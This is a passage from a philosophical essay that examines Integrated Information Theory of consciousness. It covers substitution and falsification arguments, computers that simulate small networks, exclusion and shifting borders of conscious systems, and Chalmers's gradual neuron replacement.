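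But XOR circuits make poor reservoirs. A reservoir normally works because the effects of old inputs fade, so its state mainly reflects recent ones. In an XOR circuit where every state has a single predecessor, those effects never fade, and new inputs mix with old ones. In the small example, A is ON whenever an odd number of the inputs from the present step, two steps ago, four steps ago and so on were ON. A readout that receives only A and B cannot determine whether the latest input was ON.

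The design still works for an experiment of known length, because a suitably wired circuit of *N* ON/OFF units that starts from a known state can store a sequence of *N* binary inputs. A builder can choose a large enough circuit and use a feedforward readout to compute the responses from the circuit's state. Like an unrolled copy, the system fails if the experiment runs longer than planned.

### Seeing a cat and smelling ham

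IIT also derives the character of an experience from the structure of the complex, and the last appendix applies the same method to character. In a binocular rivalry experiment, one eye sees a cat's face and the other a red house. People see one image for a few seconds and then the other, rather than a mixture. A feedforward network could give the same reports.

Doerig and colleagues insert a recurrent network whose wiring and state, according to IIT, give it the experience of smelling ham, and again cancel its effect. The system now reports seeing a cat, but under IIT its only experience is the smell of ham. A builder could instead insert a network that has the experience of seeing a cat, but the experience would match the report only by coincidence.

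This construction assumes more than the others do. Nobody knows which network IIT would equate with the smell of ham. If the signal passes through the device, the device has to be in different states for "cat" and "house", or the later layers could not respond differently to them. Since experience in IIT depends on the state as well as the wiring, the smell might change with the report. The argument would still work, because it needs only that the experience is not of a cat when the report is "cat". To keep the smell constant, the builder could route the signal around the device, but then the device would be a separate object next to the network.

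### Which part has the experience

Doerig and colleagues write that the modified network has the Φ of the device and that the network experiences the smell. Both claims are wrong by IIT's own rules. The feedforward layers either send to the device or receive from it, never both, so φs is zero for the network as a whole. The complex is the device alone. Under exclusion, which Oizumi and colleagues describe as the claim that an experience has unique borders, no larger system that includes the device has an experience. The part that has the experience is not the part that reports, so a report of a cat is not a false report of ham.

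A supporter can add a reason for ignoring the report without relying on IIT. Almost nothing about the state of the complex affects the report. In the small example, reversing B never changes the output. In the ring of 40 gates, reversing any of the 39 that do not receive the signal doesn't change the output either. A person's speech also passes through nerves outside the complex, but if IIT has located the complex correctly, a change in the complex will often change what the person says.

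These answers weaken the smell-of-ham example, but a builder can avoid the objection about borders by adding feedback from the output and cancelling that too. In the small example, A can be made to respond to C's previous state as well, so that it turns ON when an odd number of the input, B and C are ON. D then stores whether exactly one of B and C was ON. C still repeats the input one step late, but it now influences A. By the 2023 formula, the complex consists of A, B and C and has a φs of 1.5 ibits. C, which gives the output, is then part of what IIT calls conscious, while two copying units in a row still produce the same output without any complex.

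The second answer is also hard to apply to the reservoir, because its state does determine the output. One readout could turn a state into the word "cat" and another could turn the same state into "house". IIT would assign the same experience in both cases, so at least one report would be wrong. Researchers assume that a healthy adult's words fit the experience, but they can't start from that assumption with a reservoir, because its builder chose the words.

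### Predictions, inferences and substitutions

Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, state the problem in a way that does not depend on loops or Φ. They describe an experiment using the following terms.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P | the physical systems that one could in principle have tested, each in a particular state |
| obs | the observations made on a system, which yield data sets |
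| E | the experiences that the theory allows for |
| pred | the theory's rule for getting from a data set to one or more possible experiences |
| inf | the experimenter's rule for getting from a data set to one experience |

Each data set *o* has an internal part, such as a brain scan, and a report part, such as a button press. The theory normally uses the internal part and the experimenter uses the report. A falsification occurs when the inferred experience is not among the predicted ones:

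inf(*o*) ∉ pred(*o*)

A *substitution* replaces a system *p* with another system, S(*p*), that gives the same report but for which the theory predicts something incompatible:

pred(obs(*p*)) ∩ pred(obs(S(*p*))) = ∅

The experimenter infers the same experience in both systems because their reports are the same. That experience cannot fit both of the theory's predictions, which have nothing in common, so the prediction for at least one system conflicts with the inference. For example, anyone who judges the row of two copying units and the network with the inserted pair by their outputs has to judge them alike, but IIT finds a complex in only one.

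Kleiner and Hoel call internal data and reports *independent* if any internal data can occur together with any report. They also assume that a theory is minimally informative, meaning that for every data set some other data set leads to an incompatible prediction. It follows that a substitution exists for every possible report. They conclude that, even before anyone runs an experiment, either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is false. The result also holds under a weaker condition, in which the internal data need to change only enough to reach the nearest incompatible prediction.

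The theorem covers global workspace theory, higher-order theories and predictive processing as well as IIT. Kleiner and Hoel say substitutions can come from neural networks with different hidden layers, Turing machines (idealised computers with unlimited memory), cellular automata (grids of cells that update by simple rules) and AIXI (a mathematical model of a perfectly rational agent). AIXI is a weak example, because no computer can carry out its calculations exactly and P is supposed to contain systems that an experiment could have included.

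### How much the theorem establishes

For each report, the proof supplies two systems and a mismatch in at least one of them, which is not enough to show that "every inference is wrong". If the theory is right about both systems, the inference fails for one but may succeed for the other. Supporters of IIT already accept that "I see the arrow" is true when a person says it and false when the unrolled copy does. The theorem shows that if a theory is right, no report is reliable in every system that could produce it. The theory counts as false only for someone who trusts reports from all those systems.

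One reply is to restrict the range of systems on which consciousness science builds, rather than its methods, as Usher and colleagues recommend. Albantakis's proposal to validate theories in healthy adults first has the same effect. Both approaches exclude unrolled networks and XOR rings from the tests.

Kleiner and Hoel reject such a restriction for two reasons. First, it would make the behaviour of other species uninformative, so an animal's acting as if in pain could never count against a theory that implied it felt none. Second, substitutions may exist within human brains, especially when experimenters intervene with magnetic pulses.

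The first reason applies only to an all-or-nothing restriction. Researchers can instead give a report more weight the more its source resembles a person, so that an octopus's reports get some weight and those of a ring of XOR gates get almost none. The second reason is more serious for IIT, which implies that disabling silent brain cells can change a person's experience without changing their report. Restricting the tests to people does not rule out this substitution, because it happens inside a single human brain.

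*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* similarly argues that people can agree on whether a theory has failed only if they fix the inference procedure first. It accuses IIT's supporters of changing their procedure, by trusting outward signs such as sleep and verbal report in the laboratory but rejecting the same signs when they defend the claim that a duplicate is unconscious. This is inconsistent if the signs are supposed to count everywhere, but acceptable if supporters specify beforehand which systems' reports count and keep to that when the results go against them.

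Kleiner and Hoel hold that IIT's strange prediction that a grid is conscious does not count against the theory unless it conflicts with an inference about the grid's consciousness. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel says this could be the inference that a system with very simple behaviour does not have a high degree of consciousness. Many people find this plausible, but it is an assumption about consciousness, and Tononi rejects it.

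Kleiner and Hoel use temperature to answer the possible objection that the theorem would also undermine ordinary physics. Physicists can measure the motion of molecules with one instrument and the temperature with another, and compare the results. In consciousness research, the physical state of the subject determines both the brain scan and the report, and nobody measures the experience separately.

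A supporter of IIT can question this contrast. A thermometer also responds to moving molecules, and it measures temperature because of how temperature relates to that motion. If an experience is the structure of a complex, and the complex produces the report, a report can track an experience in much the same way. The real advantage of thermometers is that many kinds exist and agree with one another over a wide range of materials. Researchers have no comparable second instrument for checking the reports of an unfamiliar device.

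### Theories that follow reports too closely

A theory can avoid all mismatches by basing its predictions on the reports themselves. Suppose a theory holds that people are conscious of exactly what they report. Prediction and inference then agree whatever happens in the experiment, so the experiment cannot test the theory. Kleiner and Hoel call this *strict dependency*, meaning that the report data determine the data that the theory uses. Their second theorem shows that such a theory is either already false or impossible to falsify.

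They apply this to behaviourism and, more tentatively, to global workspace theory, arguing that the workspace contains what a person can report. The second application is doubtful because it treats everything a person could report as report data, whereas the report data in an experiment are the button presses and words that researchers collect. Researchers can look for widespread brain activity in a scan and compare it with what the person says, and the two might disagree.

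*No Substitute for Functionalism* argues in reply to the first theorem that substitutions do not exist for a broad class of functionalist theories. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* answers this kind of criticism with the second theorem. If a theory's predictions have to change whenever the inferences do, the theory escapes falsification only by becoming untestable.

The same paper extends the dilemma to theories about computation. Every input-output function that a program can compute has a shortest program that computes it. If a theory treats some longer program for the function differently from the shortest one, swapping the two gives a substitution. If it treats all programs for the function alike, its predictions depend only on the function, and the paper calls the theory trivial.

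The last step does not follow, because a complete input-output function contains far more than the reports in an experiment. A theory might hold that only systems able to learn new words are conscious. This theory is about behaviour, but it could conflict with a report, such as one of pain from a device that could learn nothing. A theory based on behaviour is untestable in this sense only if it relies on the same behaviour as the experimenter's inference.

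In the paper, Hoel argues mainly that language models are not conscious. A network with a single hidden layer can approximate the answers of a fixed language model, and a lookup table can reproduce the network's answers. Hoel argues that only a trivial theory could class the table as conscious, and that any theory based on a difference between the model and the table fails because their answers are the same. If so, no testable theory could class the model as conscious, and Hoel infers that it is not. The blogger jackmastermind, in *Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails*, disputes that inference, which assumes that a testable theory covers everything that is conscious. Supporters of IIT reject an earlier step, because they do not accept that systems with the same answers must be classed the same way.

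### Lenient dependency

Kleiner and Hoel think a theory could fall between the cases that the two theorems cover. They define *lenient dependency* as a relationship in which reports and internal data are neither independent nor strictly tied. They knew of no theory or testing method with this property. To achieve it, researchers would have to find new ways of inferring experience or build theories that have the right link to the existing ways of inferring it.

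Memory is a simple example of how behaviour partly constrains what is inside a device. A device that can repeat any list of twenty digits must store at least 67 bits, because there are 10²⁰ possible lists. This holds whether the device uses loops, layers or a table. But it can store more than 67 bits, and in any format, so its answers do not fully determine what is inside it.

A partial tie between predictions and reports is not enough to protect a theory. Suppose a theory held that a device is conscious of exactly as many bits as it can store. Someone could add memory that the device never uses, which would change the theory's prediction but not the device's answers. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* therefore adds to the definition the condition that no system someone could build may produce mismatches across the whole range of reports.

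Proponents might weaken the theory to claim only that a device is conscious of at most as much as it stores. Added memory would then not count against the theory, but no device could recall more than it stores, so recall could never refute the theory either. If the theory specified a particular brain area as the store, people who recalled more than that area could hold would refute it. But a builder could then move the memory elsewhere and obtain a substitution. A theory needs a tie that could conceivably fail, so that experiments can test it, but that no builder can break. A law of nature would provide one. For example, any device that erases information must give off a minimum amount of heat, though nobody has connected consciousness with a law of this kind.

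Hoel's candidate is continual learning, which is close to the plasticity that the 2026 paper on plastic networks proposes. But an unrolled copy with fixed connections can match a plastic network's behaviour for any finite time. If the copy counts as learning because it improves with practice, a theory based on learning again depends only on behaviour. If learning requires physical connections to change, the copy gives the same reports without learning, and the theory faces the same substitution as IIT.

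## A computer that simulates the network

Each duplicate discussed so far had to be designed for one particular job. A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in memory, so it can do a new job without rewiring. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024; revised March 2025) applies IIT to such a machine. The paper pairs small networks of ON/OFF units with a basic computer that simulates them exactly. According to IIT, the computer does not have the experience of the network it simulates.

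### Four units and 117

The simulated network consists of four logic gates, P, Q, R and S, which together form one complex whose Φ is high for such a small network. The computer described in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) has 117 units. Four data units, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the present state of the simulation. Other registers hold the program, which is the network's transition table. A multiplexer, a circuit that uses some signals to select among others, combines the present state with the table to find the next state. Buffer units store the result until a clock lets it pass to the data units. The cycle takes eight updates, and the simulated state stays the same until the cycle ends.

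The table for four deterministic ON/OFF units has 16 rows of four entries, so 64 ON/OFF values can describe any network of this size. Loading a program means setting the units that hold these values. The wiring stays the same for all of the roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible tables.

The computer matches PQRS indefinitely, whereas an unrolled copy eventually stops matching it. A critic can therefore use this pair in the unfolding argument without stating how long the experiment will last. Unlike the three counters, the two systems are not transition equivalent. The computer's 117 units have about 1.7 × 10³⁵ possible states, while PQRS has 16. Finding the states of PQRS in the computer requires a mapping that reads four particular units once every eight updates and ignores the other 113. The computer's units also have to run eight times as fast as the gates of PQRS to keep pace.

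At the level of single units, the computer as a whole has a φs of zero. It breaks into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. Marshall and colleagues also had the computer simulate WXYZ, a network that follows Rule 110. Under this rule, a unit turns ON if it or its right-hand neighbour was ON, unless the unit and both its neighbours were all ON. The cause-effect structure of WXYZ is very different from that of PQRS, but the computer's own structures remained simple and very similar. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) makes the stronger claim that these structures would be the same whatever network the computer simulated.

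These results hold under the 2023 version of IIT 4.0. Under the 2025 formula, PQRS would not be a complex either, because its gates make no errors. For future work, Marshall and colleagues propose adding randomness to both the target and the simulator, using a neuromorphic computer, which has a more brain-like design.

### Why the program need not matter

IIT considers the computer's states under every program it could hold. Loading a new program therefore changes only the computer's present state, not its transition table. In the 2014 preprint of *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch apply the same reasoning to real machines. They would treat physical components such as transistors as the elements, and they expect to find many tiny complexes at the very fast time scale of the computer's clock.

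But φs depends on a system's state as well as its wiring, so a program could in principle change φs. A miniature computer that simulates the copying pair shows how. Two data units, A′ and B′, hold the simulated state, and eight program units hold the table's four rows of two entries. Each program unit keeps its own value.

Suppose first that each data unit can look up its next value in a single update. With the copying table as the program, A′ and B′ affect each other exactly as A and B do. The program units are background, so under the 2023 formula A′ and B′ form a complex with a φs of 2 ibits, like the original pair. Changing only the program, so that each unit keeps its own state, splits the complex into two single units.

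In an ordinary computer, the lookup takes several gates. Suppose two more units, M and N, perform the lookup, then A′ copies M and B′ copies N. With the copying program, M takes the value of B′ and N takes the value of A′. The four units form a ring, with influence running from A′ to N to B′ to M and back to A′. When all four are ON, the ring is a complex with a φs of 2 ibits. However, the single added layer of gates makes it a different network from the copying pair it simulates, with a different cause-effect structure.

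The clock in the 117-unit computer probably separates the data units further. Between updates, each data unit keeps its value, so the units don't influence one another, just as the tollbooth counters don't when no coin arrives. The clock would also explain why the whole computer scores zero, since a clock normally sends signals to the other parts and receives none back.

Tononi and Koch argue that real computers should break up because each digital component has few inputs and outputs. Under IIT 4.0, that cannot be the whole reason, because each gate in Mayeux's XOR ring has only three inputs and feeds only three gates, yet the ring has an enormous Φ. Marshall and colleagues point to bottlenecks, central components through which most influence has to pass. They argue that their computer would still break up if it were made large enough to simulate anything. This is plausible for larger machines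 of the same design, but they analysed only the small one. A manufacturer could also build an XOR ring into a processor. According to IIT, that part of the machine would then be conscious, though its experience might have nothing to do with the program.

### Which groupings count as units

IIT searches for the scale at which Φ is highest, so the units need not be transistors. Chalmers has asked why that search does not find the simulated network. A standard computer can implement networks with a positive Φ, so the simulated network ought to be among the descriptions that IIT compares. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, answer that Φ is low at every level of description because the simulated network acts only through underlying components such as a serial processor.

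This answer is incomplete, because nerve cells also act on one another only through smaller components, their molecules, and supporters of IIT do not exclude nerve cells for that reason. A complete answer requires the rules for grouping components.

Barrett and colleagues list three choices that affect the result: how to divide matter into components, how long a time step lasts, and what counts as a component's state. For a nerve cell, the state could be whether it fires or how many times it fires in a given period. A larger unit can be an average over its parts or a *black box*, which hides the parts and keeps only the relation between inputs and outputs. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (2016) compares the Φ of a system's smallest elements with its Φ under every possible black-boxed description.

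Mayner and colleagues show that larger units can still score higher than smaller ones under the 2025 formula, using two units that follow an imperfect AND rule. Whether the two score higher as one larger unit or as two small ones depends on how noisy they are.

But a group of parts counts as a unit only if it itself meets a version of IIT's postulates. Its parts must affect one another, and any cut between them must change their joint effect. Marshall and colleagues argue that without this condition, one could build an integrated system from components that are not themselves integrated.

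The miniature computer shows how the condition excludes a simulated network. If one groups M with A′ and N with B′, and reads the result every second update, the two groups behave like the copying pair. But inside the first group, influence runs only from M to A′, so the group's φs is zero and it is not a unit. Adding program units to the group does not make it a unit, because they send signals to the rest and receive none.

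In the larger computer, the simulated P depends on P′, the stored table, the multiplexer, the buffer and the clock. Q, R and S depend on much of the same machinery, and two units of one system cannot share parts. Marshall and colleagues report that the groups that do qualify as units under IIT do not correspond to the simulated network, and that the bottlenecks prevent a complex with high Φ from forming at larger scales too.

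The condition on units could also be a problem when IIT is applied to brains. In a simplified nerve cell, signals pass one way, from the synapses to the cell body and then to the axon, so the cell would fail the condition as M and A′ do. Real nerve cells have some internal feedback, because impulses also travel back into the branches that receive signals. Nobody has calculated whether this feedback makes a nerve cell a unit by IIT's rules. If it does not, the units of human experience would have to be at some other scale.

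### The conscious grid and its simulation

In the 2014 discussion on Aaronson's blog, commenter Alexander Vlasov cited IIT's predictions that a conventional computer simulating every cell in Aaronson's brain would be unconscious and that a large, simple grid could be highly conscious. He asked whether this meant that the grid would be conscious but an exact simulation of it would not.

Aaronson replied that one could perfectly simulate any system with a large Φ using another with a small Φ, such as two giant components joined by a weak link. One would then have to call the first system conscious and the second unconscious, although they behaved alike and, in some sense, differed only in Φ.

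IIT has the consequence Vlasov suspected, at least for a computer of the kind Findlay and colleagues analysed. Aaronson's example is less suitable because each of the two giant components could be a complex, in which case the simulation would contain two experiences instead of none. The grid and its simulation also differ physically in ways that anyone can check without calculating Φ. For instance, a computer that handles one gate at a time needs a million lookups to reproduce one step of a million-gate grid. The disagreement is over whether such differences matter to consciousness.

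The puzzle is harder for IIT when the simulated system is a brain. Most people don't believe that a grid of XOR gates is conscious, so they have no reason to expect its simulation to be. But a simulated brain would speak, remember and solve problems as the original person did, and people regard one another as conscious largely because of those abilities.

### What the functionalist answers

In the 2015 version of *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch consider a computer that simulates every nerve cell and synapse in a person's brain. It would reproduce the person's behaviour and all the relevant functional roles inside the brain. They accept that functionalists, whose view they oppose, therefore have even more reason to call this computer conscious than they would for a machine that only acts like a person.

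*No Substitute for Functionalism* makes a similar point about Turing machines. A universal machine can imitate any other machine if it receives a description of that machine along with the input. If the description counts as part of the universal machine's starting state, both machines receive the same input. The paper argues that the functional relationship between them is preserved, even though their internal states differ and one may take more steps than the other. The 117-unit computer imitates PQRS in this way, using a description stored in its program registers.

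A sceptic might object that such a relationship exists only for an observer who chooses the mapping, since with enough freedom one can pair the successive states of a rock with the steps of any computation. Campero and colleagues give the common reply that a physical system carries out a computation only if it would also have given the right results for other inputs. The computer passes this test. If an experimenter changes P′ at the start of a cycle, the computer goes on to the state that PQRS would have reached after the same change, whereas a rock doesn't respond in any corresponding way.

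Tononi and Koch reply that the brain is real and the simulation is virtual. They compare consciousness to mass, because a computer simulating a giant star does not bend space-time around itself. The comparison illustrates their view but does not support it, because some simulations have the property they simulate. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator actually adds. Functionalists think consciousness is like addition in this respect, while supporters of IIT think it is like mass.

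Proponents of IIT have a better reply, based on the theory's rules for units. The mapping from the computer to PQRS may be reliable, but the parts assigned to P must also form a unit through their effects on one another, and they do not. A functionalist can accept this description of the computer and ask, as with the three counters, why experience should depend on whether the parts form a unit. The next section covers a separate functionalist argument, based on replacing neurons one at a time.

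*Only what exists can cause* goes further and describes the computer as an aggregate of "dust" that does not genuinely exist as one thing and therefore cannot cause anything as a whole. Only its smaller parts, such as individual transistors, cause anything. This conclusion depends on IIT's special sense of existence, in which a thing exists only if it has irreducible power over itself. In the ordinary sense, a computer that opens a tollbooth gate exists and causes the gate to open.

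### What IIT denies

Campero and colleagues define computational functionalism as the view that computational organisation determines consciousness. They sort objections to the idea that digital machines can be conscious by the level of description at which each applies. We can also use these levels to identify where PQRS and the computer match.

| Level | What one compares | PQRS and the computer |
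|---|---|---|
| 1 | inputs and outputs | the same |
| 2 | the method of getting from one to the other | the same sequence of simulated states, reached in different ways |
| 3 | physical structure | different |

Campero and colleagues also grade objections by strength. A degree 1 objection is an objection to computational functionalism that leaves open whether a digital machine could be conscious. At degree 2, the right structure for consciousness would be hard to realise in such a machine, and at degree 3 it would be impossible. They place IIT at level 3, degree 3.

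According to IIT, a computer could do everything a person does, but this would not settle whether it has any experience. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) calls this a particularly strong form of anti-functionalism, because even the high-level functional architecture of the software on a conventional computer would make no difference to whether it is conscious. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* notes that the properties IIT relies on are not distinctively biological. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as a person.

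A degree 3 objection is too strong if "digital machine" means any device made of logic gates, since Tononi's grid and Mayeux's ring are both such devices. Marshall and colleagues limit their conclusion to conventional computers with separate memory and processing, and leave open whether it applies to neuromorphic and quantum machines. IIT's formulas alone support only a degree 1 objection. The stronger claim about conventional computers also depends on the analysis of their wiring, which so far covers one small machine.

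Some functionalists could agree with IIT about that machine. It looks up the whole network's next state in a complete table, so it resembles Blockhead more than a simulation that calculates what each cell does. A functionalist who thinks the method matters could deny that it has the right organisation. The complete table would also be useless for a brain, because it doubles in length with every added unit and has about 10⁹⁰ rows for only 300 units. A practical brain simulation would have to calculate each cell's state from the cells connected to it. Findlay and colleagues are more cautious about this case, writing that a computer could "possibly" simulate the neurons in a human brain without replicating the person's experience.

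## Small changes that move the border of a conscious system

The computer and the network it simulates differ in almost every physical respect, but IIT can also classify two networks differently when they differ by only one weak link.

### A link that fades

Suppose units A and B copy each other and both are ON, but B now copies A correctly only with probability *r*. A still copies B perfectly. Both units are then ON again at the next step with probability *r*. If a cut severs the link from A to B, B turns ON half the time, and the probability falls to 1/2. By the 2023 formula, the loss is

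*r* × log₂ [ *r* / (1/2) ] = *r* log₂(2*r*)

Cutting the perfect link from B to A would lose *r* ibits. Cutting both links would lose *r* log₂(4*r*) ibits, which IIT divides by two when it compares cuts. When *r* is between 0.5 and 1, both *r* and the halved figure exceed *r* log₂(2*r*), the loss from cutting the noisy link, so the noisy link is the weakest point. The losses are the same on the cause side.

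| *r* | Loss when the noisy link is cut (ibits) | Φ, 2023 version | φs, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.158 | 0.63 | 0.158 |
| 0.9 | 0.763 | 3.05 | 0.152 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The pair's two distinctions and two relations each contribute *r* log₂(2*r*) to Φ, so Φ is four times the loss. In the 2023 version, φs equals the loss, except at *r* = 1, where all the cuts tie and the rule for ties raises φs to 2.

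The amount of experience falls smoothly as the link gets worse, but the pair counts as one conscious system until *r* reaches 0.5. At *r* = 0.501 the pair is a complex with a φs of about 0.0014. At 0.5 it is not, and since neither unit affects itself, no complex remains. Someone watching a device at each of these two values would need about a million steps to tell them apart with any confidence. A link that is usually wrong carries as much information as one that is usually right, so the pair is a complex again below 0.5.

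A supporter of IIT can reply that the sharp line separates no consciousness from almost none, because the pair at 0.501 has a Φ of only about 0.006 ibits. In the replies that Horgan collected, Mindt adds that IIT looks false only to someone who thinks consciousness is all-or-nothing. In this example, consciousness under IIT comes in degrees but also begins at an exact point.

### When two candidates change rank

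The reply about tiny amounts does not work when two candidate systems share units. Albantakis and colleagues describe a six-unit lattice that forms a single complex. After a slight change to its wiring, the six units together have a φs of 0.15, but four of them have a φs of 0.27. Under exclusion, those four are the main complex, and the other two form a second complex with a low φs.

Viewed from outside, the six units still behave as an integrated whole, nearly as much as the four do. The structure that IIT identifies with the experience changes far more. It has to shrink from the original lattice's 27 distinctions to at most 15, the limit for four units.

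Albantakis and colleagues do not show the wirings in between, but a network of two units is enough to find the point where the border moves. Let B always copy A. Let A keep its own state with probability *m* and otherwise copy B. With both units ON, the 2023 formula gives these scores:

| *m* | φs of A and B together | φs of A alone | The complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.320 | 0.313 | A and B |
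| 0.46 | 0.311 | 0.324 | A alone |

Changing *m* by one percentage point changes the probability of any next state by at most one percentage point. When both units are ON, it doesn't change these probabilities at all, because both units stay ON. Yet B drops out of the conscious system. Both scores stay well above zero and neither jumps, but their order changes, and under exclusion the border goes around the system with the higher score.

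At about *m* = 0.453 the two scores are equal. Candidates that overlap and tie exclude each other, and B alone scores zero, so at that exact value the network contains no complex at all. (Under the 2025 formula, both candidates score zero in this state for every *m*, because the state repeats with certainty.)

IIT's defence of the jump is its principle of maximal existence. Albantakis and colleagues argue that if a set of units counts as a single thing because it has the highest φs, any set that overlaps with it must be excluded for the same reason. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory: A Consciousness-First Approach to What Exists*, describe this as a competition for existence. Sets that lose may still be "extrinsic entities", which hold together well enough for an observer to treat them as things but do not exist for themselves. Tononi and Boly put the human body, the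 heart and the whole brain in this class. On their account, the conscious part of the brain is a smaller region, mostly towards the back of the cortex, and the rest of the brain is excluded, like the two units left out of the modified lattice.

This explains why IIT allows only one of several overlapping systems to be conscious, but it doesn't make the change in experience any smaller when a different system comes to have the most integrated information. The next section discusses whether such a sharp border is arbitrary.

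### Nations and conversations

Exclusion also compares a person with every larger system the person belongs to. Until about 2009, Tononi's theory allowed conscious systems to overlap. A system with some integrated information counted as conscious unless it was part of a larger system with more, so a nation could be conscious alongside its citizens.

In *Why Tononi Should Think That the United States Is Conscious*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2012) reasoned that the country has some integration because Americans exchange a great deal of information. His first guess, on Tononi's premises, was that at a suitable time scale the United States has a stream of experience at least as rich as a small mammal's.

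Schwitzgebel's *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2014) gives a more general version of the argument that does not depend on IIT. Materialists believe that rabbits are conscious. They should also accept consciousness in aliens that behave much as we do but have a very different physiology, since refusing would be prejudice in favor of life on Earth. If they accept such strangely built aliens, they have no principled reason to reject a being because its parts are spread out in space. The United States is such a being, and its parts exchange information and respond to the world together.

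Tononi had meanwhile adopted exclusion, which blocks the conclusion as long as a citizen's brain has a higher φs than the country. But in Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* (2015), Horgan imagines the members of a workshop communicating so obsessively that the group's score exceeds their own. Exclusion then implies that the group becomes conscious and its members become zombies. Horgan adds that the same could happen to an infatuated couple or to the United States.

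The members would keep talking and would still say they were conscious. Under IIT, a set of parts can serve as one unit of a larger system if it is more integrated than any system made from only some of those parts, and the complex in a person's brain meets that condition. But Tononi and Boly hold that a unit has no internal structure from the perspective of the complex it belongs to. The group's experience would therefore not contain its members' thoughts.

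A supporter can answer that real groups are far from this point. Speech carries very little information compared with what passes between the two halves of a brain, so a cut between two people removes little integrated information, and under the exclusion postulate the conscious systems are the individuals, not the group.

The answer also rules out some examples in the literature, such as Schwitzgebel's suggestion that a big enough election might integrate so much information that the voters lose consciousness, and that a single extra vote could trigger this. During the count, nothing flows back from the tally to the voters, so the electorate and the tally together have a φs of zero, however many people vote.

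In *The Problem with Phi*, Cerullo (2015) discusses another of Schwitzgebel's cases, in which a tiny conscious organism becomes part of someone's brain. Cerullo says that the person would immediately lose consciousness, because the brain and the organism together form a larger conscious entity. This does not follow from exclusion alone. If the organism sits among the brain's cells without joining the person's complex, the two do not overlap and both can be conscious. If it joins, the enlarged system replaces the old complex only if its φs is higher, and then an experience remains, with a slightly different border. The person's experience would be replaced by the organism's only if the organism had the higher φs and shared units with the person's complex.

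These replies concern what is likely. They do not refute the principle that enough communication would end the members' separate experiences, and that the last increase needed could be very small.

### Consciousness that depends on other things

Hedda Hassel Mørch argues in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?* (2019) that the trouble arises because exclusion makes consciousness an extrinsic property. A person's height is intrinsic, since nobody can change it by changing only the person's surroundings, while being the tallest person in the room is extrinsic, because a taller person can walk in. Consciousness seems to be like height, since even poison gas can end it only by doing something to the brain. But exclusion requires a conscious system to have the highest integrated information among overlapping systems, and a system can lose that status through a change in its surroundings alone.

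Mørch's most vivid case is a grid of connected brains. Ten brains have a low score as a group. Adding brains slowly raises the group's score and leaves each brain's own score unchanged. The grid's score eventually exceeds that of each brain, perhaps when the trillionth is added. At that moment, all the brains lose their separate consciousness, including those so far from the new connection that no signal from it has reached them.

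Tononi replied to Mørch that noise in the connections would at some point stop the score from rising. The limited patch size in noisy XOR grids supports this. Mørch answers that a noiseless grid still seems possible in principle, and that a grid of simpler conscious elements, which score lower than brains, might outscore them even with noise. The second answer matters more because it requires no departure from the laws of nature. The two-unit network above shows the effect at the smallest scale. At *m* = 0.46, A is conscious alone, but it would stop being conscious if a change in its surroundings gave the pair the higher score.

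Split-brain patients are a more realistic case. Surgeons have cut the bundle of fibres that joins their two hemispheres, and according to IIT each hemisphere then has its own experience. If surgeons could repair the bundle, both hemispheres would lose their separate experiences at some point during the repair. Whether each hemisphere was conscious by itself would therefore depend on a change outside it, since the bundle lies outside both.

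Giving up exclusion would not completely solve the problem, because φs itself depends on background conditions, a point Mørch credits to Tononi. In the miniature computer that simulated the copying pair, changing the program split one complex into two. The split occurs even when both data units are ON and would stay ON under either program.

Mørch thinks this is compatible with IIT's axiom that experience is intrinsic, because a system can have effects on itself, as the matching postulate requires, and still need the right surroundings.

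Mørch also defends IIT by arguing that its rivals face the same choice. In global workspace theory, for example, if a brain area forms a workspace, the same area minus one nerve cell almost certainly forms one too. Either both the full area and the smaller one are conscious, and a brain contains many overlapping minds, or only the largest such area is conscious, and whether an area is conscious again depends on what lies outside it. According to Mørch, almost any theory has to give up the claim that consciousness is intrinsic, the claim that conscious systems do not overlap, or the claim that consciousness is made up of more basic properties.

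Mørch suggests that IIT should give up the last one. Physical systems would then *cause* a new, unified experience when their integrated information became the highest, and the simpler experiences of their parts would fuse into it. The experience would be intrinsic, although what caused it would still be extrinsic. This requires new fundamental laws that physics could not detect and abandons the identity between experience and causal structure on which IIT rests. Keeping the identity and accepting that consciousness is partly extrinsic seems to me a smaller change to the theory, although it leaves Mørch's grid of brains just as strange.

 

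### Replacing a network piece by piece

Gradual replacement changes what a network is made of without changing what it does. Chalmers (1995) argues in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that experience depends on a system's functional organisation and not on its material. In his thought experiment, a surgeon replaces a person's nerve cells one at a time with silicon chips, each of which responds to its neighbours as the old cell did. If the final silicon system feels nothing, experience either vanished at a single replacement or faded along the way. Chalmers finds a sudden disappearance implausible. If experience faded, someone halfway through would describe a vivid red while having only a faint experience, and would be badly wrong about it without being confused or ill. Chalmers concludes that the experience most likely stays the same. Mogensen explains in *How to Resist the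 Fading Qualia Argument* that the argument is meant to rule out unconscious duplicates under the actual laws of nature, which leaves open whether they are conceivable.

IIT agrees with Chalmers about the simplest kind of replacement. If each chip reads the same neighbours, follows the same rule and qualifies as a single unit, the table of transitions stays the same, and so do φs, Φ and the border, at every step from the first chip to the last.

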